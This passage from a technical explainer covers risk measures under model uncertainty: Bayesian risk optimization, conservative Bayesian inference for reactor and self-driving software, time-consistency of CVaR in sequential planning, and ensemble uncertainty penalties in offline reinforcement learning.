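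The models' disagreement does matter if the loss is a total over many uses. For 100 uses of A, the 95% CVaR of the number of harms is about 13.5. It would be 5.4 if A's probability of harm were known to be 0.02, and it is 6.9 for B. We need no separate penalty for disagreement, because the distribution of the total already reflects the uncertainty about A's probability, which all the uses share. For a single use, a law-invariant measure can reflect the disagreement only if we apply it to the models' probabilities.

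### Bayesian risk optimization

Wu and colleagues' method, Bayesian risk optimization, applies the measure to the models' average losses. The user first chooses a family of distributions with an unknown parameter $\theta$ and calculates the posterior for $\theta$ from the data. For each option $x$, let $H(x,\theta)$ be the average loss if $\theta$ is the true value. This average is uncertain because $\theta$ is, so the user applies a risk measure $\rho$ to it and picks the option with the lowest result:

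$$\min_x\; \rho_{\theta\sim\text{posterior}}\left[H(x,\theta)\right].$$

Wu and colleagues study four choices of $\rho$: the mean, the mean plus a multiple of the variance, VaR and CVaR. For a yes-or-no harm, $H$ is the probability of harm under each model. A's 90% CVaR of 0.11, calculated earlier from the ten estimates, is therefore an example of this method.

Cakmak, Wu and Zhou (2020), in *Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, describe Bayesian risk optimization as lying between averaging over the models, which adds no caution, and distributionally robust optimization, which guards against the worst distribution in a chosen set. Unlike distributionally robust optimization, applying CVaR to a posterior gives an unlikely model less influence than a likely one.

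The method can require a lot of computation when no formula gives the average loss under a model, because the user then has to simulate it. With 1,000 models and 1,000 simulations of each, evaluating one option takes a million simulations. Cakmak and colleagues reduce the work by estimating which direction improves the score and moving the decision that way in small steps.

Using too few simulations also creates false disagreement between models. All ten models give action B a probability of 0.03, but if an engineer estimates each probability from 100 simulated trials, the ten estimates will typically have a standard deviation of about 0.017 by chance. Adding one standard deviation would then raise B's score from 0.03 to about 0.047. With 10,000 trials per model, the standard deviation falls to about 0.002.

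### One measure for chance, another for doubt

Bayesian risk optimization averages over chance within each model, so it accounts only for the risk that comes from not knowing which model is right. Suppose that under all ten models, an old machine has a 4% chance each year of needing a repair that costs 1,000. A new machine costs the same amount every year, but that amount is 30 under nine models and 150 under the tenth. Bayesian risk optimization treats the old machine as a certain cost of 40 a year, so it counts only the new machine as risky. A composite measure can account for both kinds of risk, because it applies one risk measure within each model and another to the results across models.

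| Measure within each model | Measure across models | Old machine | New machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 40 | 42 | Old |
| Mean | CVaR at 90% | 40 | 150 | Old |
| CVaR at 90% | Mean | 400 | 42 | New |
| CVaR at 90% | CVaR at 90% | 400 | 150 | New |

The second row, Bayesian risk optimization, suits a company with hundreds of such machines, because breakdowns average out but a mistake about the new machine's cost affects every machine at once. The third row suits an owner of one machine who couldn't pay a bill of 1,000. The variance formula by Maccheroni and colleagues has the same two-level structure, with a penalty on chance and a heavier one on doubt about the model.

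*A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ma, Chen and Xu, 2024) extends composite measures from single decisions to repeated ones and shows that its framework includes several existing methods as special cases. In a test on spread betting, a form of betting on market movements, the approach gave less variable results than standard risk-averse and distributionally robust methods. The advantage was greatest when past market data was scarce.

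Using CVaR at both levels can be much more cautious than using it once at the same confidence level. In CVaR's dual formula, an adversary may multiply probabilities by up to 10 at 90% confidence. With CVaR at both levels, the adversary can make one model ten times as likely and then make a bad outcome within that model ten times as likely. The total factor is 100, which a single CVaR allows only at 99% confidence or higher. Suppose there are ten equally likely models, of which nine give a 4% chance of a 1,000 bill and the tenth gives a 10% chance. The 90% CVaR of the overall distribution is 460, but two nested 90% CVaRs give 1,000.

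For a single yes-or-no harm, applying a risk measure within each model adds little, because each model's distribution depends only on the probability of harm. It can also hide differences between models. A 95% CVaR turns any probability of 0.05 or more into 1, so it would treat a model that gives 0.11 the same as one that gives 0.90, while the mean would distinguish them.

### When data are plentiful

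As data accumulate, the posterior usually approaches a normal distribution, a result known as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Wu and colleagues use it to show that with many observations $n$,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha \approx \text{posterior mean} + z\,\frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \text{posterior mean} + \frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\alpha}\,\frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt n}.$$

For a normal loss, the multipliers $z$ and $\varphi(z)/(1-\alpha)$ are 1.64 and 2.06 at 95% confidence. The term $\sigma_x/\sqrt n$ is the standard error of the option's average loss. It is large if the average loss depends strongly on the unknown parameter, or if each observation reveals little about that parameter. If we are counting how often a harm occurs, $\sigma_x$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

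With plenty of data, choosing between VaR and CVaR amounts to choosing how many standard errors to add. A 95% VaR and an 87.5% CVaR both add about 1.64, so they rank options almost identically, and it matters little which measure has better properties. The variance version's penalty is proportional to $\sigma_x^2/n$, so it shrinks faster. A hundred times as much data divides the standard error by 10 and the variance by 100.

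The multiplier also eventually stops mattering, because all four versions converge to the true average loss. If a harm occurs in 1% of trials, the standard error is about 0.01 after 100 trials, as large as the probability, and about 0.001 after 10,000 trials.

Under the approximation, VaR and CVaR also serve as upper confidence bounds. In large samples, the 95% VaR of an option's average loss exceeds the true average loss for about 95% of the datasets that could have arisen, and the 95% CVaR does so for about 98%. These rates hold for an option fixed in advance. If someone picks the option with the lowest bound, the optimizer's curse makes that bound less reliable.

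If the chosen family doesn't contain the true distribution, the penalty can shrink towards zero although the model is still wrong.

With few observations, the penalty can outweigh the average. Wu and colleagues warn that with around 20 observations and a confidence level of 99%, the method may come close to minimising the standard error alone. It then mostly chooses the option with the least uncertain estimate, even if another has a much lower estimated loss.

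### Two actions with the same average

The normal approximation is also poor when data are scarce, as an example with two new actions shows. Suppose an engineer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every probability of harm between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $h$ harmful and $s$ harmless trials of an action, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters $1+h$ and $1+s$, and its mean is $(1+h)/(2+h+s)$.

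The engineer has tried one action 98 times without harm, so the posterior for its probability of harm is beta(1, 99). The other action caused harm in 9 of 998 trials, so its posterior is beta(10, 990). Both posteriors have a mean of 0.01.

| | Little-tested action, beta(1, 99) | Well-tested action, beta(10, 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Standard deviation of the probability | 0.0099 | 0.0031 |
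| Mean plus two standard deviations | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| VaR of the probability at 95% | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| CVaR of the probability at 95% | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| Normal approximation to that CVaR | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| CVaR of the harm itself at 95% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last row can't distinguish between the actions, while every measure of the spread in the probability favours the well-tested one.

The figures for the little-tested action follow from its beta(1, 99) distribution. The chance that the true probability exceeds $x$ is $(1-x)^{99}$, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% VaR, 0.030. The average of the values above any level $v$ is $v + (1-v)/100$, so the CVaR is about 0.030 + 0.010 = 0.040.

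That posterior has a long upper tail, like an exponential distribution. Its 95% VaR happens to be almost exactly two standard deviations above the mean, but its 99% VaR is about 3.6 above. The 99% VaR is therefore 0.045, whereas the normal approximation gives 0.033. The approximation is much closer for the well-tested action, whose posterior is more symmetric because it is based on ten times as much data.

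The choice of risk measure can reverse a decision. Suppose a third action has a known harm probability of 0.035, so it scores 0.035 under both VaR and CVaR. The little-tested action scores 0.030 under a 95% VaR, which makes it the better choice, but 0.040 under a 95% CVaR, which makes the third action better.

The prior matters at least as much. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. It lowers the mean after the 98 harmless trials from 0.010 to 0.005 and the 95% VaR from 0.030 to 0.019. The VaR for the well-tested action barely changes, from 0.016 to 0.015. Applying a cautious risk measure to the posterior does not correct for a prior that was too optimistic.

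### Conservative Bayesian inference

Researchers in software reliability, including Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao, have worked on this problem for systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In their approach, conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports. The assessor then uses the test results to update every prior consistent with those beliefs, and reports the least favourable answer. Like Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, this method takes a worst case over a set of distributions, but the set comes from stated beliefs instead of being inferred from someone's choices.

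Suppose an engineer is 90% sure, before any testing, that an action's harm probability is at most 0.001, and wants to claim that it is at most 0.01. The engineer has no view on how the other 10% is spread. A theorem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) implies that if no harm occurs, the worst prior puts the whole 90% at 0.001 and the other 10% just above 0.01. A harm-free record favours low probabilities, so the worst prior places the 90% as high as the stated belief allows and the 10% as low as it can be while still contradicting the claim.

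Write $a$ for the prior confidence, $\epsilon$ for the 0.001 and $b$ for the 0.01. After $n$ trials without harm, the lowest possible posterior confidence in the claim is

$$\frac{a(1-\epsilon)^n}{a(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}.$$

With 98 trials, this is 95.6%. The uniform prior gives 63%, because it assigns a probability of 0.1% to the range that the engineer is 90% sure about. So a worst case over priors can be more favourable than a standard prior if the assessor has strong evidence from elsewhere.

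The number of trials required depends heavily on how strong that evidence is. For 95% confidence, the engineer needs 83 harm-free trials if $a$ is 90%, 326 if it is 50% and 569 if it is 10%. A classical test, which uses no prior, needs 299. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing $a$ partly on how many similar systems, verified in the same way, met their targets.

The main application is to self-driving cars, where the question is how many miles a car must drive without a fatality to support a claim that it is as safe as a human driver. Human drivers cause about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than that needs 69 million miles. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million, while the classical test requires 275 million.

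The results differ when failures have occurred. In another of their examples, there have been 43 fatalities and the claim is that the car is 20% safer than human drivers. Even with 90% prior confidence, the conservative method requires about 79 billion miles, while a uniform prior requires about 6 billion.

No amount of testing can support a claim stronger than the stated belief. The engineer's belief always allows a prior that puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.001, so even a million harm-free trials can't justify a limit of 0.0005. To justify a lower limit, the engineer would need evidence for a further belief about lower probabilities.

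### How much comes from the shape of the prior?

The approach can also measure how much a conventional prior adds to what an assessor knows. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how many demands software must handle without a failure to show that it will handle its next 46 correctly with a probability of about 99%. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of the failure rate, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, and take the worst prior that matches them, which raises the requirement to 46,861. The extra demands are needed because the assessor no longer assumes the uniform prior's detailed shape within those ranges, an assumption few assessors could defend.

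In 2013, Strigini and Povyakalo studied an even simpler set of beliefs, in which an assessor states the probability that the software has no faults but says nothing about how often faulty software would fail. Suppose that probability is 90%. If the software has worked $n$ times, the worst-case probability that it also works the next $n$ times is about 97.4%, whatever $n$ is. For the next $10n$ times, it is about 93%. The claim is strongest over short periods, because a fault rare enough to have caused no failures so far is unlikely to cause one soon.

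A single failure invalidates this argument. It proves that the software isn't fault-free, and the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out software that fails every time, so the worst-case probability of future success falls to zero. Salako and Muhammad don't consider this too conservative, since it reflects how little the assessor claimed to know. The assessor can avoid the problem by adding a justified belief that any faults are probably minor.

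### Conservative about what?

The worst prior depends on the question. Suppose the engineer above has seen 30 harm-free trials and wants the posterior mean instead of confidence in a limit. The worst prior for the mean puts the doubtful 10% at a harm probability of about 0.034, which gives a mean of 0.0023. Reusing that prior for the claim that the harm probability is at most 0.01 would give a confidence of 96%, but the true worst case is 92%. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question always errs towards optimism.

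Using evidence from a different setting raises a similar problem. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality in one city, enough to support the claim above, and the company wants to make the same claim in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. Zhao and colleagues find that it needs about 19 million more miles there if the assessor is 99% confident of this, and about 170 million more if the assessor is 80% confident.

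Beyond some point, more safe driving in the first city can increase the miles required in the second. If there is a 20% chance that the second city is more dangerous, a very long safe record in the first fits well with the possibility that the first city is exceptionally safe for the car and the second is not. The worst-case prior gives that possibility more weight as the record grows.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Adverse conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the paper uses these figures to support 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. The paper finds that winter evidence increases confidence about summer only up to a limit, which depends on the assessor's prior beliefs.

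These calculations find the worst case over priors but keep the rest of the statistical model fixed. They treat each trial or mile as independent, although one patch of fog can cause several failures in a row. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence greatly changed the conclusions.

The records can also be too coarse. A car's safety monitor can fail by missing a hazard or by raising a false alarm, but some logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. To address this, they include the assessor's uncertainty about the types of failure in the calculation.

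## What happens when risk-averse choices come in sequence?

Most of the examples so far involve a single decision or one decision repeated many times, but robots and taxis make a series of different decisions, each of which affects the options available later. A system designed to keep average loss low can plan the series one step at a time. With most risk measures this method fails, and the plan that looks best at the start can look wrong halfway through.

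### Planning backwards

The standard model for such problems is a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in some state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. It then incurs a loss $\ell$ and moves to a new state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. To find the policy with the lowest average total loss, we start at the last step and work backwards with the Bellman recursion,

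$$V(s) = \min_a\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell + V(s')\right],$$

where $V(s)$ is the lowest average loss from state $s$ onwards.

This works because we can calculate the average loss over a whole sequence by taking the average remaining loss in each state the system might reach next and weighting it by that state's probability. Lowering any of these averages can only lower the total, so the best plan for the sequence consists of the best plans for its parts. Past losses add the same amount to every option, so the system can ignore them.

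### Changing the plan halfway

An example adapted from *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) shows that the standard deviation lacks these properties. A courier's first leg is equally likely to be on time or an hour late. On the second leg, the courier can drive straight to the customer or wait an hour first. Suppose the courier scores each plan by its mean delay plus two standard deviations.

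| Plan for the second leg | Total delay in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wait | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wait if the first leg was on time | always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The plan that wastes an hour whenever things go well gets the better score. But a courier who arrives on time and scores the second leg afresh will choose a delay of 0 over a delay of 1, and drive on. Waiting never helps, so giving the original plan the better score is another violation of monotonicity. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that a planner who cares about variance may deliberately seek losses after unexpectedly good results.

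CVaR is monotone, but it can still lead to a change of plan. The next example is based on a decision tree from *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023), with the rewards converted into minutes. A dispatcher sends a van north or south with equal probability. The southern route takes 110 minutes. In the north, the driver can choose the ring road, which takes 120 minutes, or a tunnel, which takes 20 minutes with probability 0.6 and 170 minutes with probability 0.4.

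Suppose the driver wants the lowest average time over the worst 70% of cases. Before leaving, the driver plans to take the ring road if sent north, because that plan averages 117.1 minutes and planning to take the tunnel averages 127.1. Once the dispatcher has sent the van north, the average is 120 minutes for the ring road and 105.7 for the tunnel, so the driver switches. The preference changes because all the tunnel's good outcomes lay outside the worst 70% of cases before departure, but half of them fall within it once the southern route is ruled out.

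A plan is time-consistent if the choices that look best at the start still look best when the time comes to make them. Neither the driver's plan nor that of the woman betting on Ellsberg's urn is time-consistent, because both use a worst case over a set of probabilities, and the worst case changes when news arrives.

### The difficulty of limiting variance

A driver who is willing to stick to the original plan still has to find it. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy achieves at least a given mean reward with at most a given variance. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

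Even telling whether a policy with zero variance exists is hard. Suppose a process stops at once with probability one half, for a total of 0. Otherwise the system goes through $n$ steps, and at step $i$ it must choose between gaining and losing a fixed amount $r_i$. The variance is zero only if the total is 0 in the second case too, so the system has to split the amounts into two groups with the same sum. This is easy for 1, 2, 3 and 4, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, but it is a well-known hard problem for long lists of large numbers. Maximising the average total here is trivial, because the system takes the gain at every step.

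Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give exact and approximate algorithms that are practical when the rewards are small whole numbers and the policy can use the running total of rewards. If a policy can depend only on the time and the current state, the problem stays hard even with small numbers. Randomising can also help. Suppose the variance must not exceed 0.5, and the system chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0 and a random reward with mean 1 and variance 1. Always choosing the random reward breaks the limit, but choosing it with probability 0.2 gives a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.36.

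The problem remains open in practice. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes an algorithm for total rewards over a fixed number of steps and claims that no efficient approach existed before. A new algorithm may work well on many real problems, but the hardness result makes it unlikely that any algorithm could be fast on all of them.

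### One measure for the total, or one at every step

A static risk measure applies once, to the total loss. Planning with static CVaR is possible if the state includes the running total of losses. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula writes CVaR as a reserve $c$ plus a multiple of the average excess over $c$, minimised over $c$. Once we fix $c$, only an average is left to minimise, and the Bellman recursion works again. The state needs the running total because the excess depends on it. We then repeat the calculation for different values of $c$ and keep the lowest result.

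The best reserve for the van is 110 minutes. In the north, the ring road exceeds that reserve by 10 minutes and the tunnel exceeds it by an average of 24 minutes, so a driver who remembers the reserve stays with the ring road. The driver who switched to the tunnel had in effect chosen a new reserve of 20 minutes.

Because the running total can take any value, tracking it turns even a process with a few states into one with infinitely many, and researchers have often considered the method inefficient for this reason. The method also stops distinguishing between actions once the total can no longer exceed $c$, since every action then has an excess of zero. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) shows that several policies can share the best CVaR, and gives an algorithm that picks the one with the best average among them.

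A nested risk measure is applied at each step to that step's loss plus the measured risk of everything after it. This replaces the average in the Bellman recursion with the risk measure. The resulting plan is time-consistent by construction, and the system doesn't need to store past losses.

But the caution can compound. Suppose a system faces two independent 10% chances of losing 1. The chance of losing 2 is 1%, so the worst 10% of cases contain 1% with a loss of 2 and 9% with a loss of 1, and the static CVaR at 90% is 1.1. The nested measure first replaces the second chance with its own CVaR, which is 1, then does the same with the first, for a total of 2. With ten such chances, the average loss is 1 and the static CVaR is about 2.8, but the nested measure gives 10, the loss if all ten go wrong.

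Nesting can also make a system less cautious, although for independent losses subadditivity guarantees that nested CVaR is never below static CVaR. In the van example, a planner that minimizes nested CVaR over the worst 70% of cases chooses the tunnel and assigns the whole plan a risk of 108.8 minutes, although the plan's static CVaR is 127.1 minutes. The calculation in the north averages the bad outcome with good ones, and the planner uses only that average when it compares north with south. A nested 90% CVaR is therefore not a stricter version of a 90% limit on the total, and someone who cares about the total can't tell from it how well they are protected.

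### Why entropic risk is an exception

With entropic risk, the static and nested calculations agree. The measure depends on the average of $e^{\theta L}$, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta(L_1+L_2)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta L_1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta L_2}\mid \text{first step}\right]\right].$$

The inner average is $e^{\theta\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the entropic risk of the second loss given what happened in the first step. The total therefore has the same risk as $L_1 + \rho$, which is what the nested calculation computes. With $\theta = 2$, each of the two 10% chances has an entropic risk of about 0.247, and the total has a risk of 0.494 by either method.

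With entropic risk, past losses multiply the exponential of every option's loss by the same factor, so they can't change the ranking. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that, with an exponential utility function, a modified Bellman equation finds the best policy without any extra memory. Entropic risk approaches the mean for very small $\theta$ and the worst case for very large $\theta$, and past losses don't change the ranking under either of those measures. Entropic risk still has its disadvantages from the single-decision case, including its dependence on units. If the total gives less weight to later losses, $\theta$ must also shrink over time, so the best action can depend on the date as well as the state.

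### A limited budget of errors

CVaR planning also protects against mistakes in the model. In the dual formula for CVaR, an adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $1/e$, where $e$ is the tail share. In a sequence, an outcome is a whole path of states. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, let the adversary multiply the probability of the transition at step $t$ by a factor $\delta_t$, as long as the factors along every path satisfy

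$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T \le \frac{1}{e}.$$

They proved that the highest average total loss the adversary can cause equals the static CVaR of the total.

The budget for the two 10% chances is 10. The adversary can make the first loss certain, which uses up the whole budget on that path and leaves the second chance at 10%. The average loss is then 1.1, which is the static CVaR. An adversary with a fresh budget of 10 at every step could make both losses certain, which gives the nested value of 2.0. Chow and colleagues therefore regard nested measures as very conservative.

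As with a single decision, a 95% CVaR guards against any path being up to twenty times as likely as the model implies. It does not protect against transitions that the model gives zero probability, because twenty times zero is still zero.

### An error in a popular method

Chow and colleagues also built a planning algorithm on this idea. Its state records a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of the running total. Of the cases that pass through a state, the risk level is the share that belongs to the overall tail. It is easier to handle than the running total because it has fixed limits, and the algorithm interpolates between a few chosen levels. They tested the algorithm on path planning over a large grid and claimed that it finds the best policy for every confidence level at once. Many later papers adopted the method, including some on automated driving.

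Hau and colleagues showed that the claim is wrong. The recursion gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy that ignores the risk level, but the mistake appears when the algorithm also chooses the actions.

Suppose the van's driver now wants the lowest average over the worst half of cases. The adversary chooses a weight $w$ for the north and gives the rest to the south. If the driver always takes the ring road there, the average is $110 + 10w$, so the adversary sets $w$ to 1 and the CVaR is 120. If the driver always takes the tunnel, the adversary sets $w$ to 0.4 and the CVaR is 134. The lowest CVaR the driver can achieve is therefore 120.

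The recursion, however, picks the best action separately for every risk level, as if the driver could see $w$ before choosing. Such a driver takes the ring road when $w$ is below 0.6 and the tunnel when it is above. The adversary's best reply is $w = 0.6$, and the algorithm returns a CVaR of 116, which no policy can achieve. At that weight the two roads look equally good, and a system that picks the tunnel has a true CVaR of 134. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't fix this.

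VaR doesn't have this problem, because its formula has no adversary. The planner chooses both the actions and how to divide the tail between states, so the order of the two choices doesn't matter. Hau and colleagues derive a correct recursion for VaR and point out that the older CVaR method, which tracks the running total, is unaffected.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain that the error arises when no assignment of risk levels both produces the true CVaR and matches the actions the policy takes. They also prove that the recursion's errors always understate a policy's risk, which is worse for a safety calculation than overstating it.

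They also rule out a simple repair by proving that, in some problems, no single policy based on the state and the risk level is best for every starting tail share. Their proof uses a tree with three options, but the van's two are enough to show the conflict. With a tail share of 30%, the ring road is best. All the tail cases are then in the north, where they make up 60% of the cases, so the risk level there is 0.6. With a tail share of 80%, the tunnel is best, and the tail again includes 60% of the northern cases, so the risk level there is again 0.6. A single policy would have to choose both roads in the same state at the same risk level. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each tail share that matters.

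### Agents that learn as they act

A system that doesn't know the right model can learn about it as it acts. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process includes the history in the state, and with it the posterior over the models. The planner can then consider what each action would reveal as well as the loss it would cause.

Rigter and colleagues, whose automated taxis appeared in the first section, apply a static CVaR to the total reward in such a process. They show that the adversary has one budget to divide between raising the probability of bad models and raising the probability of bad luck within a model. A single CVaR is therefore less cautious than a separate one for each kind of uncertainty, which would give the adversary two full budgets.

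Their algorithm treats planning as a game between the agent, which chooses actions, and the adversary, which changes the transition probabilities. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind many game-playing programs, to simulate many possible futures and concentrate on the branches that look most important. The adversary can choose from a continuous range of changes, so the algorithm uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose which change to try next.

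The algorithm was tested on a betting game and a driving problem. In the betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet in six rounds without knowing the probability of winning. In the driving problem, the agent doesn't know how long different types of road take to drive. The table gives the average reward in the worst 3% or 20% of 2,000 runs, so larger numbers are better. Each risk-averse method was optimized for the tail share in its column.

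| Method | Betting, worst 3% | Betting, worst 20% | Driving, worst 3% | Driving, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse tree search | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Chow's recursion with the posterior in the state | 10.00 | 20.77 | too slow | too slow |
| Chow's recursion on the average model | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Gradual adjustment of a policy | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
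| Tree search for the best average | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

The tree search is best in only one of the four columns, though it is close to the best in the others. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that it "significantly outperforms" the alternatives. Its advantage is that it never does badly, while every other method that could run on both problems fails in at least one column. Caution also lowers the average result. In the betting game, the search that maximizes the average ends with a mean of 59 units, while the version that guards against the worst 3% of outcomes ends with 10, the amount it started with.

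The failure of the average model shows why the posterior matters. The average probability of losing a round is 1/11, so a planner that treats rounds as independent puts the chance of six losses in a row at about 1 in 1.8 million. Under the actual prior, that chance is about 1.9%, because the agent may be in a game that it nearly always loses. As with the 100 uses of action A, the same uncertainty affects every round.

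Hau and colleagues include this work among the papers whose optimality claims fail, because it extends Chow's recursion. The measured rewards are still valid. But the recursion used as the benchmark in the betting game isn't guaranteed to be optimal, so performing close to it doesn't prove that the tree search is nearly optimal.

### Caution about the posterior at every step

Lin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, chose a nested measure instead, because they wanted time-consistent plans. Their method extends Bayesian risk optimization to sequences. With $\mu$ for the current posterior and $\mu'$ for the updated one, the recursion is

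$$V(s,\mu) = \min_a\,\rho_{\theta\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\ell + V(s',\mu')\big]\Big].$$

As in the single-decision version, the planner applies the risk measure $\rho$ only across the models' averages. It now does so at every step and plans to update the posterior after each one.

The caution can still compound, because the planner may guard against a different model at every step. Suppose a system uses action A once and then another action for which a different one of the ten models gives the high estimate, again 0.11 against 0.01 from the rest. Under any single model, the expected number of harms is at most 0.12, which is also the 90% CVaR across models for the two actions together. The nested calculation gives about 0.21, because it uses one model's high estimate in the first step and the other's in the second, although the two models can't both be right.

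Solving the recursion exactly is slow because the posterior can take infinitely many values. Lin and colleagues use the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to fix a reserve for each step, approximate the remaining problem with one function per action, and then improve the reserves gradually. In their tests, the approximation took less than a tenth as long as the exact method and gave similar results. It produces an upper bound on the optimal value, but there is no guarantee of how close that bound is.

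One test was another betting game, with a win paying twice the stake. For each of 100 datasets, the planners saw 10 past results and then played six rounds. When the true probability of winning was 0.45, the cautious planner, using a 40% CVaR, gained 8.8 on average. A planner that took the observed frequency of wins as the true probability gained 6.3, and its results varied much more between datasets. A distributionally robust planner never bet and gained nothing. When the planners saw 100 past results instead of 10, the planner that used the observed frequency gained slightly more than the cautious one, 9.5 against 9.3.

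Much of the cautious planner's higher average gain came from learning. In 40 of the 100 datasets, the observed frequency was so low that betting looked unprofitable, and the planner that trusted it never bet. The cautious planner also held back at first, but it kept updating its posterior and started to bet when later rounds went well. A planner that updated its posterior and averaged over it would have had the same advantage, but the comparison doesn't include one. The cautious planner could learn without betting because the game reveals each round's result even to players who don't bet. If the only way to learn about an action is to try it, a cautious planner may never find out that the action is safe.

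Ma and colleagues use composite measures that also cover chance within each model. They prove that, under certain conditions, their policies approach the best policy for the true model as data accumulate. One condition is that the posterior concentrates on the true model, so the candidate models have to include it. Another is that the risk measured within a model changes only slightly when the model is slightly wrong.

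## Do uncertainty penalties work in learned systems?

Large learned systems can rarely solve the recursions of the previous section, so engineers usually train several networks instead and subtract a multiple of the networks' disagreement from the estimated reward. This penalty often helps systems that learn from fixed data, although the best multiplier varies between datasets and is sometimes zero. The evidence is thinner for language models. In both settings, the penalty works only if the networks disagree when they are wrong, and networks trained in similar ways may make the same errors.

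### Learning from a fixed dataset

Suppose a robot has to learn from a log of past behaviour and can't try anything new until it has finished. Each entry records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. A network called a critic learns to estimate the value of each action, which is the total reward expected to follow it. The critic's training target is the recorded reward plus its own estimate of the next state's value, assuming the robot takes the action with the highest estimated value there.

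But the best-looking action may be one that nobody took in that state, so the critic's value for it is only a guess. The highest of several guesses is usually too high (the optimizer's curse), and this error enters the training target and inflates the values of earlier states. Trying the action would soon correct the estimate, but a robot that learns only from the log cannot try it.

The usual remedy is an ensemble of critics, which tend to agree about actions that are common in the log and disagree about the others. Here is an example with five critics, where higher rewards are better.

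| | Action common in the log | Action missing from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Five estimates of the value | 48, 49, 50, 51, 52 | 33, 43, 53, 63, 73 |
| Mean | 50 | 53 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 14.1 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 48.6 | 38.9 |
| Minimum | 48 | 33 |

If it used only the mean, the robot would choose the untried action. Subtracting more than about 0.24 standard deviations from the mean reverses the choice, and so does using the minimum. The lower value also replaces the mean in the training target, so the overestimate no longer spreads to earlier states. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as an algorithm that relies on the data where there is plenty and assigns low values elsewhere, even if the true values there might be high.

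Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates acts like a standard-deviation penalty whose multiplier depends on the number of critics. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, the lowest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16 and the lowest of ten 1.54. Adding critics therefore makes the robot more cautious, even if the engineer doesn't intend it.

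Picking the action with the highest lower bound limits the robot's loss, provided that every estimate's margin of error contains the true value. If the margin for the best action is $m$, that action's lower bound is at most $2m$ below its true value. The chosen action has a lower bound at least as high, and its true value can't be below that bound. The robot therefore loses at most $2m$ compared with the best action, however little it knows about the others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) extends this reasoning to whole policies. With pessimism, the robot can compete with any single policy that the data cover well, whereas the guarantees without pessimism require data that cover every policy the robot might consider.

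This proof assumes that the margins are right. In practice, the margin is the critics' disagreement multiplied by a factor that someone has to choose.

### How much should the system subtract?

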